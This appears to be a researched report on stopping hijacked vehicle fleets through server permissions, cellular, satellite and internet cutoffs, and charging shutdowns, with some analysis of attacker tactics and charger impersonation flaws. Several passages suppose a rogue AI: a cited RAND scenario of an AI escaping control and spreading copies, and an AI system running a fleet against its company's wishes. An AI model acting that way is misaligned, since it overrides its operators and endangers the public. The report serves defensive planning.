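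Two Porsche bulletins show that this type of module can also stop a car without an attack or a command from anyone. *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022), sent to American workshops, warned that a malfunctioning 3G tracking module could keep the engine from starting until a technician set the immobilizer to ignore it. The bulletin appeared in the year of the American 3G shutdown, but it attributes the problem to a fault in the module and doesn't mention the lost network. *Engine Will Not Start* (2023) describes module software that could register vibration as a theft and block the engine. Neither bulletin explains what happened in Russia.

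The Porsche workarounds also weaken the design as a defense, because a thief could free a car by disconnecting the battery, just as an owner can. But a hijacker who controls thousands of vehicles remotely can't easily send someone to each one.

The Intoxalock and Delta outages suggest how long permissions would have to last to avoid false stops. In either outage, a fleet with 15-minute permissions would have stopped within 15 minutes, and a fleet with 24-hour permissions within a day. To outlast Intoxalock's eight-day outage, T − r would have to exceed eight days. But a hijacked vehicle would then keep running for more than a week after defenders cut it off, which is far too long to contain an attack. A defender who wants vehicles to stop within minutes therefore needs a much more reliable server than either company had, or a backup that can issue permissions when the main server fails.

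### What driverless cars do when the link drops

Some driverless cars already stop when they lose their connection, though their operators present this as a safety measure, not a defense against hijacking. According to a report on remote assistance by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, these cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, if they can't communicate with a remote assistant in time. The office concludes that the car effectively stops operating until it has a stable connection again.

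The companies describe different designs in their letters to Markey. Nuro, which develops driverless technology for other companies' vehicles, programs its vehicles to enter a safe state automatically if they lose all connectivity. Motional, a robotaxi company, says that if the link drops while a remote assistant is helping, the car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop where appropriate. Motional also brings its cars to a safe state when they lose connectivity at other times, partly to avoid losing track of its fleet.

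Aurora's driverless trucks seem to depend less on the link (Aurora, 2026). If a truck requests help and nobody answers, for whatever reason, it makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. But the company's policies also include plans for "continued operation" during network disruptions. This could mean that a truck that doesn't need help drives on, or only that a backup connection takes over. If it drives on, the truck is fail-open most of the time and stops only when it meets a situation it can't resolve alone. Tesla told Markey that it checks the connection before an assistant may drive a car remotely, but it didn't explain in its letter what a robotaxi does when the link fails on the road.

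None of these letters includes the time between a car losing its connection and pulling over, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how quickly a fleet would stop. The companies also have no common definition of a lost connection, and each decides for itself when a connection is too slow. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal standard for acceptable delay.

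The office also points out that a car may need an assistant's advice to get off the road safely. A car that loses its link in front of a confusing roadblock might have to stop in its lane. If many cars do this at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan, they can become a hazard. They are also harder to get moving again, because an assistant can't help a car without a connection. Motional may send field staff to a car whose problem it can't solve remotely. That works for a few cars at a time but would be slow for several thousand.

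A further limitation of this behavior as a defense against a hijacked fleet is that it starts only when the link is lost. An attacker who took over a robotaxi company's server would keep the link running to send the cars their destinations, so the defenders would have to cut it themselves to make the cars pull over.

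## Cutting cellular, satellite or cloud service

Defenders can ask the companies that carry a hijacker's connection to break it. A cellular carrier runs the network, a cloud provider often runs the machines behind the back-end server, and a satellite company may provide a second link. Each can cut the hijacker off without using the server he controls, but it is difficult to do so without also cutting off many other people.

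### Filtering one kind of traffic

A message sent over the internet carries a port number, which identifies the program on the receiving computer that the message is for. A carrier can discard every message addressed to one port and deliver the rest. Customers then lose only the functions that used that port.

In July 2015, Sprint, then a large American carrier, restricted traffic on its cellular network to protect cars from an attack that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had demonstrated on a Jeep Cherokee. The Jeep and Fiat Chrysler's other connected models used that network to reach the internet. *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, notes that the attack required access to Sprint's network and that Sprint had blocked the port it used.

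The block protected cars much faster than the repair did. Miller and Valasek had given Fiat Chrysler their research in advance, and the company had a software patch ready. But owners had to download the patch or take the car to a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015). The block went into effect on July 23, after a video of the hack had brought days of bad publicity, and owners and dealers didn't have to do anything. The next day the company recalled 1.4 million cars and trucks and promised to send owners the new software on a USB device. Owners who didn't install it were still protected from this attack for as long as Sprint kept the block.

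In August 2015, Valasek told a security conference that the remote hack no longer worked. He credited Sprint's block as well as the patch, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

Sprint's block worked because breaking into a Jeep gave the researchers no control over Sprint's network, so they couldn't lift the block. They also needed a live connection because they sent each command over the network in real time. As far as the published accounts show, drivers didn't need the blocked port, so the block didn't affect them.

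The case doesn't show how quickly a carrier could respond to an attack in progress. Miller and Valasek weren't trying to hurt anyone, and Fiat Chrysler knew about the flaw before the video appeared.

A filter would also do little against a server hijack. The intruders would send correctly formatted commands from the legitimate server, so the carrier could not tell them from genuine ones. The carrier would have to block all traffic between that server and the vehicles.

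### Suspending a fleet's SIM cards

A SIM card identifies a phone or a telematics unit to the carrier, which can refuse service to that card alone. Carriers do this routinely when a customer stops paying or reports a phone stolen. Manufacturers generally buy connections for their cars in bulk, so a carrier could probably suspend a whole fleet within minutes of deciding to. A manufacturer that sells in many countries may have to persuade several carriers. The carriers' other customers would keep their service, but all the fleet's owners would lose their apps and live traffic reports, including those whose vehicles the attacker had not compromised.

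Ukraine has used a version of this measure against Russia's Shahed attack drones. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drones equipped with SIM cards whose roaming blocked in Ukraine* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, as saying that each Shahed carries a SIM card from the Russian carrier Tele2. Ukraine has blocked roaming for those cards. In December 2026, TSN's *Чи справді Росія керує дронами через український мобільний зв'язок* reported that devices on Russian drones still attempt to register on Ukrainian networks, which reject them.

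The block stops working near the border, where the cards can connect through Belarusian carriers and perhaps Polish or Romanian ones, according to Mediasat's *Радник Міноборони розповів, які SIM-карти Росія встановлює у дрони «Шахед»* (2026). Beskrestnov has asked foreign carriers to end their roaming agreements with Tele2. Tele2 could suspend the cards everywhere at once, because foreign networks check with the home carrier before accepting a card, but Ukraine can't expect it to help.

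The home carrier of a hijacked fleet would normally want to cooperate, unless a hostile government ordered the hijack and the cars carried SIM cards from that government's carriers. Other countries would then be in Ukraine's position and could only refuse roaming on their own territory.

Drone builders can also use SIM cards that defenders don't know about. Investigators found Polish SIM cards in Russian drones downed in Poland (Heins, 2026, *Polish SIM cards found in Russian drones downed in Poland*). A remote hijacker can't put new cards into 10,000 cars, although some newer vehicles have embedded SIMs that can switch carriers by download.

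Russia has suspended mobile data on unknown SIM cards before checking them. Jacobs, in *Russia is cutting mobile data for travelers for up to 24 hours*, reports that in 2025 Russian carriers began cutting data for up to 24 hours on any SIM card that had just returned from a foreign network. Owners can restore service sooner by calling the carrier or solving a captcha. The Record adds that a similar blackout for foreign SIM cards had begun a month earlier. Some people in border areas lost service without leaving Russia because their phones had connected to a foreign mast. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, judged the benefits limited and the block easy to bypass.

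Such a rule would be a nuisance for ordinary road traffic. A telematics unit can't solve a captcha, so a truck returning from abroad might be offline for the whole day unless its owner reached the carrier.

### Taking the back-end server offline

If the hijacker's orders all pass through one server, defenders can stop them by disconnecting it. The company's administrators can do this almost immediately if they still control the server. Intoxalock paused some of its own systems as a precaution during the March 2026 attack. But the intruders may have locked the administrators out. The company would then have to ask its cloud provider to disconnect the machines or, if it owns them, send someone to unplug the cables. The provider would want proof of the caller's identity, since a fake request would be an easy way to disable another company's fleet.

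Disconnecting the server affects every vehicle that depends on it, regardless of carrier or country. For a large carmaker, that means millions of owners. Large companies also tend to keep copies of a server in several data centers so that service continues if one is lost, and defenders would have to disconnect every copy.

An attacker who has already changed the vehicles' software may have programmed them to contact a second server that the attacker controls. The carriers would then have to block that server's address too, if anyone could find it, or suspend the vehicles' SIM cards.

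### Switching off mobile data in a region

Defenders who don't know which SIM cards or servers the attacker is using can switch off mobile data for everyone in an area. Russia has done this thousands of times since May 2025 as a defense against Ukrainian drones.

Authorities restricted mobile internet in 40 regions over that month's holidays, according to The Insider's *We're back to good old text messages*. The shutdowns multiplied after Ukrainian drones attacked four air bases in early June. Na Svyazi, a Russian group that monitors outages, counted at least 1,470 in July, more than twice the previous monthly record of 655. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *روس بلا إنترنت*, citing another monitoring group, reports 68 in May and 1,600 to 2,000 a month from July onward. On September 21, 2026, monitors reported restrictions in 59 regions, according to Antoniuk's *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings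 about incoming drone attacks* (2026).

The Insider describes two ways of cutting mobile internet, based on an interview with Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society. In one, a regional emergency headquarters declares a drone threat and sends letters telling carriers to shut off mobile data in a particular district. In the other, the authorities block the base stations' internet addresses with filtering equipment. The letters produce uneven results because one carrier misses the notice or carries it out wrongly, and another may stay online to win customers. In 2025 mayors, governors and emergency officials could all order a shutdown, and carriers had no clear guidance on when to restore service. Drivers in the Rostov region adapted by carrying two phones with SIM cards from different carriers.

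A vehicle whose telematics unit can roam between carriers could stay connected through the same gaps. To stop a hijacked fleet, a regional shutdown would have to simultaneously cut off every carrier the vehicles can use.

### Whether the shutdowns stop drones

Russian authorities say the shutdowns keep drones from using cellular networks for navigation or targeting. The idea is plausible. In September 2025 Andrii Hnatov, chief of Ukraine's General Staff, also announced plans to limit 4G and 5G capacity locally to keep Russian drones off the network, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s General Staff Plans to Restrict Mobile Internet During Russian Attacks*.

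*Ukraine considers restricting mobile Internet in areas targeted by Russian "Shahed" drones*, an article on the business site Liga.net, reports that the drones use the mobile network to send back their coordinates, altitude and speed, which helps the Russians plan later routes around air defenses. Operators don't steer the drones over the network. A drone can also use nearby base stations to recover its position when jamming interferes with its satellite navigation. A shutdown would remove both aids, but a drone with good satellite reception could still reach its target.

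The strongest support for Russia's shutdowns comes from a critic, the Russian cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan, who told Antoniuk that they certainly reduce the number of attacks "to some extent". But he pointed out that attacks had increased over two years of shutdowns, and that drones can use satellite navigation and radio links.

Klimarev thinks the authorities have misunderstood how the drones work. He says military airfields have hardly any mobile coverage, and that officials decided the shutdowns worked because no drone came after they cut the internet, when perhaps none was on its way. In RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, calls the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" because the government is accepting growing economic loss and disruption of civilian life. He adds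 that it has to black out large areas and that many Ukrainian drones can navigate in other ways. UNIAN's *Регулярні відключення мобільного інтернету готують росіян до цифрової ізоляції*, a summary of an NBC News report, quotes one Russian pro-war blogger who sees no evidence that the shutdowns affect the strikes and another who says the Ukrainians simply switched to satellites.

The rise in attacks mostly reflects how many drones Ukraine launches, so it doesn't show whether shutdowns work. A better test would compare how often drones hit their targets in districts with a shutdown and in similar districts without one. Neither side cites such a comparison. Shutdowns probably hinder some drones, but they haven't stopped the attacks.

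A mobile internet shutdown may have contributed to deaths in 2025, when drones hit the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. According to Antoniuk, no siren sounded, and residents couldn't read the warnings on Telegram because mobile internet was disrupted. Na Svyazi argued that the restrictions had failed to divert the drones and that a timely warning could have saved the victims.

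The disruption to daily life is easier to establish. The Insider describes shops whose card terminals stopped working, taxi drivers who had to find Wi-Fi to receive orders, and small pharmacies that closed because they couldn't verify the mandatory digital labels on medicines. In one St. Petersburg supermarket, shoppers without cash abandoned full carts near the exit. According to UNIAN, parents of children with diabetes couldn't use monitoring apps to check their children's blood sugar. The government keeps a list of approved sites and apps that should work during a shutdown. The emergency ministry's app is on the list, but Darbinyan says its alerts may still fail because they pass through Google servers that aren't.

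### How far drones resemble road vehicles

A hijacked van and a long-range drone can both carry a cellular modem, a satellite receiver and a stored route. But a drone's builders expect somebody to cut its link, and they can add a second SIM card, a radio or a satellite terminal before launch. A remote hijacker is limited to the equipment the manufacturer installed, which in most cars is one cellular modem and perhaps Wi-Fi. Cutting service would therefore probably affect a civilian fleet more than Russia's disappointing results against drones suggest.

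Ordinary cars also lack the software to follow a stored route without a driver. An attacker who locks or immobilizes them by remote command can do nothing further once the connection is cut.

A driverless car is more like a drone, because it can reach a destination by itself and may need the network only for occasional help. Whether it keeps driving after losing its connection depends on how its makers programmed it. A state that planned an attack using such a fleet months ahead could also prepare the cars' software for a network shutdown, as drone builders do.

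### Restricting a satellite service

A satellite operator can cut off terminals across a whole country without anyone on the ground. In early 2026, SpaceX cut off Russian forces that were using its Starlink internet service in Ukraine. Russia had acquired thousands of terminals, although SpaceX prohibits the service's sale and use in Russia, and had begun attaching some to attack drones. The terminals let operators control the drones in real time and made the drones harder to jam. The Washington Times (2026) points out that SpaceX could not cut off every terminal in the country because Ukraine's army also depended on Starlink.

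Ukraine and SpaceX therefore separated the users in two steps. By January 31, SpaceX was blocking terminals that moved faster than a set speed, which cut off drones but left stationary ground users online. The Insider gives the limit as 90 kilometers per hour and Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* as 72. On February 2, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a white list, for which Ukrainian users had to register their terminals. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on February 5, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research center.

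Both sides confirm that Russia lost the terminals, but they disagree about the effect. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said the loss had disrupted Russian command and led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said that two weeks without Starlink had not affected its drone troops, according to blue News. Each side had an obvious reason to make its claim, but the claims may be compatible. Federico Borsari, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* that the cut probably hurt Russian command more than drones.

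OSW reports that Russian units had to use mainly traditional communications for several days. Beskrestnov says that Russia was delivering its own satellite terminals to the front in large numbers by February 9. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports that Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, though largely against positions the Russians had mapped long before. The cut therefore gave Ukraine a clear advantage for a week or two and a smaller one afterwards. A week would be ample against a hijacked fleet, which defenders need to stop within minutes or hours.

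The white list worked because the Russians couldn't register as Ukrainian users. Hijacked vehicles would already be on any such list as legitimate customers, so defenders would have to identify the hijacked fleet's terminals and cut them off individually. A speed limit wouldn't distinguish hijacked cars from others on the same road either.

A second episode shows how quickly a satellite company can restrict service, and how little its customers may be able to do about it. Overnight on October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above about 160 kilometers per hour. Nobody had warned the Ukrainians. Drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed, according to Mint. Ground units with stationary terminals barely noticed, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph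 limit* (2026). The limit was lifted on October 24 but was back by November 12, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Starshield Speed Limited Again* (2026). In late November it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

It is still unclear who gave the order. SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers it was a technical error. Elon Musk, who controls the company, said he had no control over Starshield, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government couldn't direct a private company. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Starlink and Starshield operating at 400 kph*, while TechRadar cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave it. A government that plans to rely on a satellite company in an emergency would need to settle beforehand who may order a cut and who may reverse it.

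The October crashes also qualify the Russian evidence. Drones that depend on one live link can fail as soon as they lose it, but crews prepared for a loss of service do better. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drone units continued their missions without live video when a software failure interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025.

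### Shutting down the internet

The broadest possible cut is a shutdown of the internet. Vermeer (2025) examines this for RAND, an American research organization, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. In his scenario, an AI system has escaped human control, spread copies of itself around the world and become a catastrophic threat. He considers three methods, assuming the United States acts alone and at short notice.

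The first approach targets the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the government would need to control nearly all those companies at the same time, and most are probably outside the United States.

The second method targets the domain name system, which translates names such as a company's web address into the numbers that computers use. This method is more practical because twelve organizations operate the system's root servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But it is slow, because other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numbers directly.

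The third option is to disconnect undersea cables and internet exchanges, the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible because there are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as private links and satellites.

The paper concludes that an internet shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective and would do massive economic harm and damage public safety, finance and traffic control. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet. The paper describes itself as preliminary and does not cover more local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data center.

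A hijacked fleet would be easier to cut off than the AI in Vermeer's scenario because the vehicles connect through a limited number of carriers and usually report to servers whose addresses the manufacturer knows. Blocking those connections would stop the same commands with far less damage than a broad shutdown. Shutting down the domain name system would be an especially poor choice because vehicles that had stored the server's numerical address could stay in contact with it while hospitals and banks lost their connections.

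### Which hijacks a cut defeats

Cutting service is most useful when intruders have hijacked a server. They usually don't control the carrier or the cloud provider, and if they are sending commands live, they can no longer control the vehicles once either company cuts service. This would also work against a hijacker using a stolen login, but the rightful owner can usually close the account instead, without disrupting service for everyone else.

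An insider hijack calls for the same measures, but the company that would normally request them may be the attacker. In that case, the carrier could identify the fleet's SIM cards from its own billing records. It would probably want a court order or a regulator's instruction before disconnecting a paying customer, so the legal step could take longer than the technical one. If the insider is an employee or an AI system acting against the company's wishes, the managers could make the request themselves.

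Cutting service can't stop an on-board hijack if the malicious software already has its instructions. A false update could tell 600 buses to start at eight o'clock and block particular junctions without further contact with the attacker. The attacker could also program the buses to act when they lose their connection, so the cut would trigger the attack. Cutting service would still prevent the attacker from choosing new targets, tracking the buses or infecting more vehicles over the air.

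A driverless vehicle can pose the same problem without any hostile software. Suppose a hijacker who controls a robotaxi company's server sends 500 cars to a bridge three miles away. At 20 miles an hour, the trip takes nine minutes. If the carriers suspend the fleet's SIM cards after five minutes, the cars programmed to pull over when they lose contact will stop short of the bridge, but any programmed to finish their trips will arrive four minutes later.

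Cutting service doesn't undo commands that vehicles have already received. If an attacker blocked the ignition of 5,000 vans before the carrier cut service, the vans would stay blocked, and their owner couldn't release them remotely until service returned. The defenders' own stop commands wouldn't get through during the cut either, so they would have to be sent beforehand.

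## Shutting down charging networks

Switching off chargers can stop hijacked electric vehicles that ignore stop commands and need no network connection. Unless they can charge elsewhere, these vehicles will stop when their batteries are empty, whatever the attacker has done to their software. But this takes hours, and many vehicles have other places to charge or don't run on electricity.

### How a company switches off a charger

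OCPP is the shared protocol that chargers and their servers use to communicate. Version 1.6 dates from 2015, but the Open Charge Alliance (2026), the industry body responsible for OCPP, published a test procedure for it in July 2026. The chapter *Operations Initiated by Central System* describes the commands that a server can send.

The most direct command ends a charging session. The charger stops as if the driver had ended the session in person, and unlocks the cable if necessary. But the command does not prevent someone from starting a new session immediately afterward.

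The server keeps a charger out of service by marking it unavailable. A single command can cover every connector on the charger, and the setting survives a reboot. If a vehicle is charging when the command arrives, the charger finishes that session first. To take the charger out of service at once, a company could mark it unavailable and then end the session. A script sending ten commands a second would need about half an hour to send both commands to 10,000 chargers.

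The server can also refuse to authorize a customer. According to *Operations Initiated by Charge Point*, a charger may supply energy only after authorization. However, it may keep a list of approved customers and a memory of earlier ones, and some chargers use these to start a session without waiting for the server's answer. The company would therefore also have to update the list, clear the memory, and check an optional setting that gives a refused customer a little energy so that the car can drive away.

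Finally, the server can limit a charger's power. This is gentler, but the limit has to be very low to work as a defense. A car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 100 km gains 33 km of range an hour from a charger limited to 5 kilowatts (kW). That is farther than it would travel in an hour of city driving at an average of 25 km/h.

A company can't count on every charger supporting all of these commands. *Introduction & Scope* (De Leeuw, McMahon and van Zuuren, 2017), the opening chapters of the OCPP 1.6 specification, requires only a core set of commands, including those to end a session and mark a charger unavailable. Support for power limits and stored customer lists is optional.

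### When the server is unreachable

Disconnecting the company's server doesn't switch off its chargers. De Leeuw and colleagues describe a charger as "designed to operate stand-alone" when it can't reach the server. One setting allows it to serve customers whose details are in its memory or on its list. Another allows it to serve people it has no record of, so that the company doesn't turn away honest customers during an outage, but the charger must still reject anyone marked as blocked or expired on its list. GreenFlux, a charging software company, says in its help pages that the charger's internal logic also affects what happens offline.

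A charger is fail-open with both settings on and fail-closed in practice with both off, because it then accepts no new customers. The server can change these settings remotely, so a company could make its chargers fail-closed before taking its server offline. A session in progress would probably continue, since an offline charger stores its session records and sends them later.

A charger that received the unavailable command before it lost contact should stay off. This is useful during an attack, but afterwards the company can't switch the charger back on remotely until the connection returns. If the server stayed down for a week, the company might have to send technicians to thousands of sites.

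When the connection returns, the charger reports the sessions it started offline. The server can reject them, and the charger should then stop supplying energy. But a hijacked vehicle that had been charging for an hour would keep the energy it had received.

### Refusing vehicles, closing sites and cutting the power

Refusing only the hijacked vehicles would spare everyone else, but OCPP 1.6 authorizes charging by an identifier that the customer presents, for example on a card, and the same card can pay for different cars. Plug and Charge lets the car identify itself through the cable, but *Charge It to My Neighbor* (2025) notes that it is not widely deployed. The paper also demonstrates a fraud in which one car charges at another's expense. A blocked car might get electricity this way, although the attacker would first need to extract a security certificate from a real charger.

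Commercial fleets are easier to refuse charging, because the operator probably pays through one or a few accounts. A charging company could block those accounts across its network without closing any sites. An attacker could get around the block with a card stolen from another customer, but would need a separate card for each vehicle or have to use the same card suspiciously often.

Closing a whole charging site lets fewer hijacked vehicles charge than blocking them individually, because operators don't have to identify them. It also cuts off every other customer there. This hardly matters at a depot that serves only the hijacked fleet, but at a motorway service area it could strand dozens of families within an hour.

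Defenders can also cut the electricity by having someone open the main breaker at each site. This immediately stops every charger there, including those with sessions in progress. It works regardless of the chargers' settings, even if the attacker controls the charging company's server. Because each site needs a person with access to the switch room, this method is more practical for ten depots than for a thousand curbside chargers.

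A utility can disconnect a charging site from outside, but doing so may also cut power to neighboring customers. A large depot is more likely than a curbside charger to have its own grid connection, which would let the utility disconnect it without affecting neighbors. Some sites have batteries that could keep the chargers running for a while. When the power returns, the chargers will start serving customers again unless the charging company has marked them unavailable.

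### How long the vehicles keep moving

A vehicle that can no longer charge can keep driving for a time t = sR/v, where s is the fraction of charge left, R is the range on a full battery, and v is the average speed. With a 400 km range and an average speed of 25 km/h, including stops in traffic, a full battery lasts 16 hours.

Suppose the vehicles' charge is spread evenly between 20% and 90% when the chargers shut down. The emptiest will stop after 3.2 hours and the fullest after 14.4. Between those times, the share still moving after t hours is (0.9 − t/16)/0.7, which is about 75% after 6 hours and 21% after 12. Half have stopped after 8.8 hours, slightly longer than 100 OnStar advisors would need to slow 10,000 vehicles.

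On a highway, the vehicles stop sooner but travel farther. Driving fast uses more energy per kilometer. If this reduces the range to 320 km at 100 km/h, the first vehicles stop after 38 minutes and the last after nearly three hours. Those that started with the most charge will have traveled 288 km, possibly into another country.

A driverless vehicle also uses electricity for its computers and sensors, whether or not it is moving. If a 60 kWh battery gives 400 km of range, driving at 25 km/h uses 3.75 kW on average. Adding 1 kW for electronics cuts the driving time on a full charge by about a fifth.

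The time of day can matter more than any of this. Many fleets charge overnight, so an attacker who strikes at six in the morning might find every vehicle 80% to 90% charged. At the end of a long working day, the same vehicles might be at 20% to 40%.

| Situation when the chargers go off | First vehicles stop | Half have stopped | Last vehicles stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 20–90% charged | 3.2 hours | 8.8 hours | 14.4 hours |
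| The same, with 1 kW for electronics | 2.5 hours | 6.9 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Highway driving, 20–90% charged | 0.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| City driving, 80–90% charged | 12.8 hours | 13.6 hours | 14.4 hours |
| City driving, 20–40% charged | 3.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 6.4 hours |

These times are proportional to range, so vehicles with a 300 km range would last three-quarters as long. The figures for charge and speed are assumptions, but a fleet operator could work out within minutes when each vehicle would stop, because electric vehicles routinely report their charge to their operator's server. In an on-board hijack, though, the attacker could falsify those reports.

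The calculation also assumes that the vehicles drive continuously. An attacker could instead charge them fully and leave them parked until needed, so that each had up to 16 hours of driving left when the attack began. A parked vehicle slowly loses charge, but at 1% of battery capacity a day it would still have 70% after a month, enough for 11 hours in the city. Switching off the chargers after such an attack had begun would have no effect on its first day.

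An attacker could also use the vehicles in shifts. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles with an average charge of 55% can drive for a total of 26,400 vehicle-hours. The attacker could therefore keep 500 vehicles on the road at a time for almost 53 hours, provided the parked vehicles lost little charge.

Although the batteries take hours to empty, defenders should act quickly at any site where hijacked vehicles are plugged in. A car on an 11 kW charger gains about 73 km of range an hour, ignoring losses, so each hour of delay gives it nearly three more hours of city driving. A car on a fast charger could be full before the managers decide what to do.

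### Vehicles that charge elsewhere or don't need to

Public chargers provide only part of the supply. Owners with a driveway or garage tend to charge mostly at home, and delivery and bus companies often charge at their own depots. People in apartments and drivers on long trips are more likely to rely on public chargers.

Defenders could also switch off many private chargers, which often have their own data link, but they may need to ask a different company, such as the manufacturer. ABB's *Terra AC OCPP1.6*, a guide to one of the company's smaller chargers, says that the charger connects to ABB's server by default, though its owner can choose an outside one. A city with chargers from thirty manufacturers might therefore need thirty companies to cooperate. Home chargers that have no connection, or are set to serve known users offline, would keep working.

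Nobody can remotely switch off charging from ordinary wall sockets without cutting the building's power. Such charging is slow, but a socket that delivers 2.3 kW adds about 150 km of range in ten hours, enough for six hours of city driving.

Shutting down chargers doesn't affect diesel and gasoline vehicles or conventional hybrids, and plug-in hybrids can run on their engines. Most heavy trucks, which could do the most damage in a collision, still burn diesel, so a charger shutdown can't stop them.

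Together, these gaps can leave most of a mixed fleet unaffected. Suppose that 10% of the 100,000 vehicles in a city are electric and that 70% of those can charge at home or at a depot. Switching off every public charger would then stop only 3,000 vehicles, or 3% of the total, from charging. To reach the other 7,000 electric vehicles, the defenders would have to switch off home and depot chargers and perhaps cut power to whole streets.

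Shutting down chargers makes sense mainly against vehicles that can drive themselves. A hijacker usually can't drive ordinary cars remotely, so emptying their batteries wouldn't stop him from doing anything, and their owners might need the charge to get home.

### Starving a driverless fleet

Robotaxis are usually electric, and they have no driver who could charge them at home. If a company recharges them at a small number of depots, defenders know where to find them. If Dimauro's figure of 4,000 Waymo vehicles in October 2026 were spread evenly over 40 depots, each depot would have 100 vehicles. A regulator could call the 40 site managers in an hour or two, and each manager could open the main breaker.

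A hijacker also needs someone to connect the charging cable, unless the depot has a robotic arm or wireless charging. Once depot workers know about the hijack, they can leave the vehicles unplugged, and nobody needs to send an OCPP command. A driverless car sent to a public charger could not charge unless an accomplice or a helpful passer-by plugged it in.

The fleet's need for frequent charging also helps defenders. A robotaxi that averages 25 km/h for 16 hours a day uses up a battery with a 400 km range. Private cars may go several days between charges, so defenders would have to keep the public network closed much longer to have the same effect on them.

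But cutting off depots only stops cars from recharging. A robotaxi that leaves its depot at 90% charge can drive for most of the day, and Waymo's cars could reach any target in their usual service areas in a small fraction of that time. Cutting off the depots therefore limits how long an attack can last, but it probably won't prevent the worst of the damage.

In an insider hijack, the attacker may also own the depots. A company acting on orders from a hostile government could tell its workers to keep charging the vehicles, or could have installed automatic chargers and on-site batteries beforehand. Defenders would then need the utility or the police to cut the power. If the insider is an AI system running the fleet against the company's wishes, then unless the AI also controls the doors, managers can still send someone to switch off the breaker.

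A driverless fleet seems easier to stop by cutting off charging than the same number of private cars. It might take a day instead of a week, and it would inconvenience far fewer people. Cutting off charging is therefore a useful backup if faster methods fail, especially against an on-board hijack.

### Servers that didn't check which charger was calling

A charging company can switch off a charger only if its command reaches the right device. In early 2026, CISA warned about charging platforms that could not verify this. In *Vulnerability Research Update* (2026), Mohammad Sayed and Khaled Sarieddine of Concordia University in Montreal list 12 advisories on 12 companies, covering 47 flaws they had found themselves. CISA published the first advisory in January, six more on February 26 and five in March.

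The central flaw was missing authentication, the verification of a device's identity. The servers identified each charger only by a code that wasn't secret, so an outsider who knew the code could pose as that charger. NVD's *CVE-2026-27772 Detail*, a US government entry on the platform ev.energy, states that the impostor could "issue or receive OCPP commands as a legitimate charger" and corrupt the data reported to the server.

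CISA's *ICSA-26-057-06* (2026), on SWTCH EV's platform, adds that a server could accept two connections under the same code. The newer one displaced the real charger and received the commands meant for it. When Sayed and Sarieddine connected an imitation charger in their tests, the company's later messages likewise went to it instead of the real one.

An impostor posing as a charger could make a failed shutdown look successful to a defender. The control center orders the charger off, the impostor confirms the order, and the screen shows the charger as unavailable. The real charger never received the command and may still be supplying energy. Staff could detect this by checking the site's electricity meter or sending someone to look.

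The researchers did not show that an outsider could control every charger on these networks. In OCPP, the server sends the commands that stop a session or switch off a charger. An attacker posing as one charger receives those commands but can't send them to other chargers. To control the others, the attacker would have to take over the server or the real chargers by some other means.

NVD warns that the flaw can lead to "unauthorized control of charging infrastructure". *10 Advisories and 3 Updates Published* (Coyle, 2026), which compares the February advisories side by side, quotes CISA as warning that attackers could gain administrative control of vulnerable charging stations on at least two platforms. Both warnings describe what might follow from the flaws. The demonstrated effects were impersonation, intercepted commands and false data, which are already serious for a network that defenders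 hope to use in an emergency.

There is also no evidence that criminals had used the flaws. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it issued its SWTCH EV advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27772* (2026) records exploitation of the ev.energy flaw as "none", and GCVE (2026) has the same entry for Everon, one of the companies in the March advisories. However, a successful impostor might leave few traces, so the absence of reports is only moderately reassuring.

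None of the six companies in the February advisories had responded to CISA's request to coordinate a fix, according to Coyle. He suspects they might all use the same software, since they had the same four kinds of flaw. But the researchers had earlier tested 16 live charging servers and found missing or weak authentication in every one, so the mistake may simply be common.

EVMAPA, the company in the January advisory, did answer. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-022-08*, it said it connects the chargers it supplies through its own private network and that operators can use encrypted connections. It also planned to add an authorization check for newer chargers. A private network makes impersonation harder because outsiders can't reach the server as easily.

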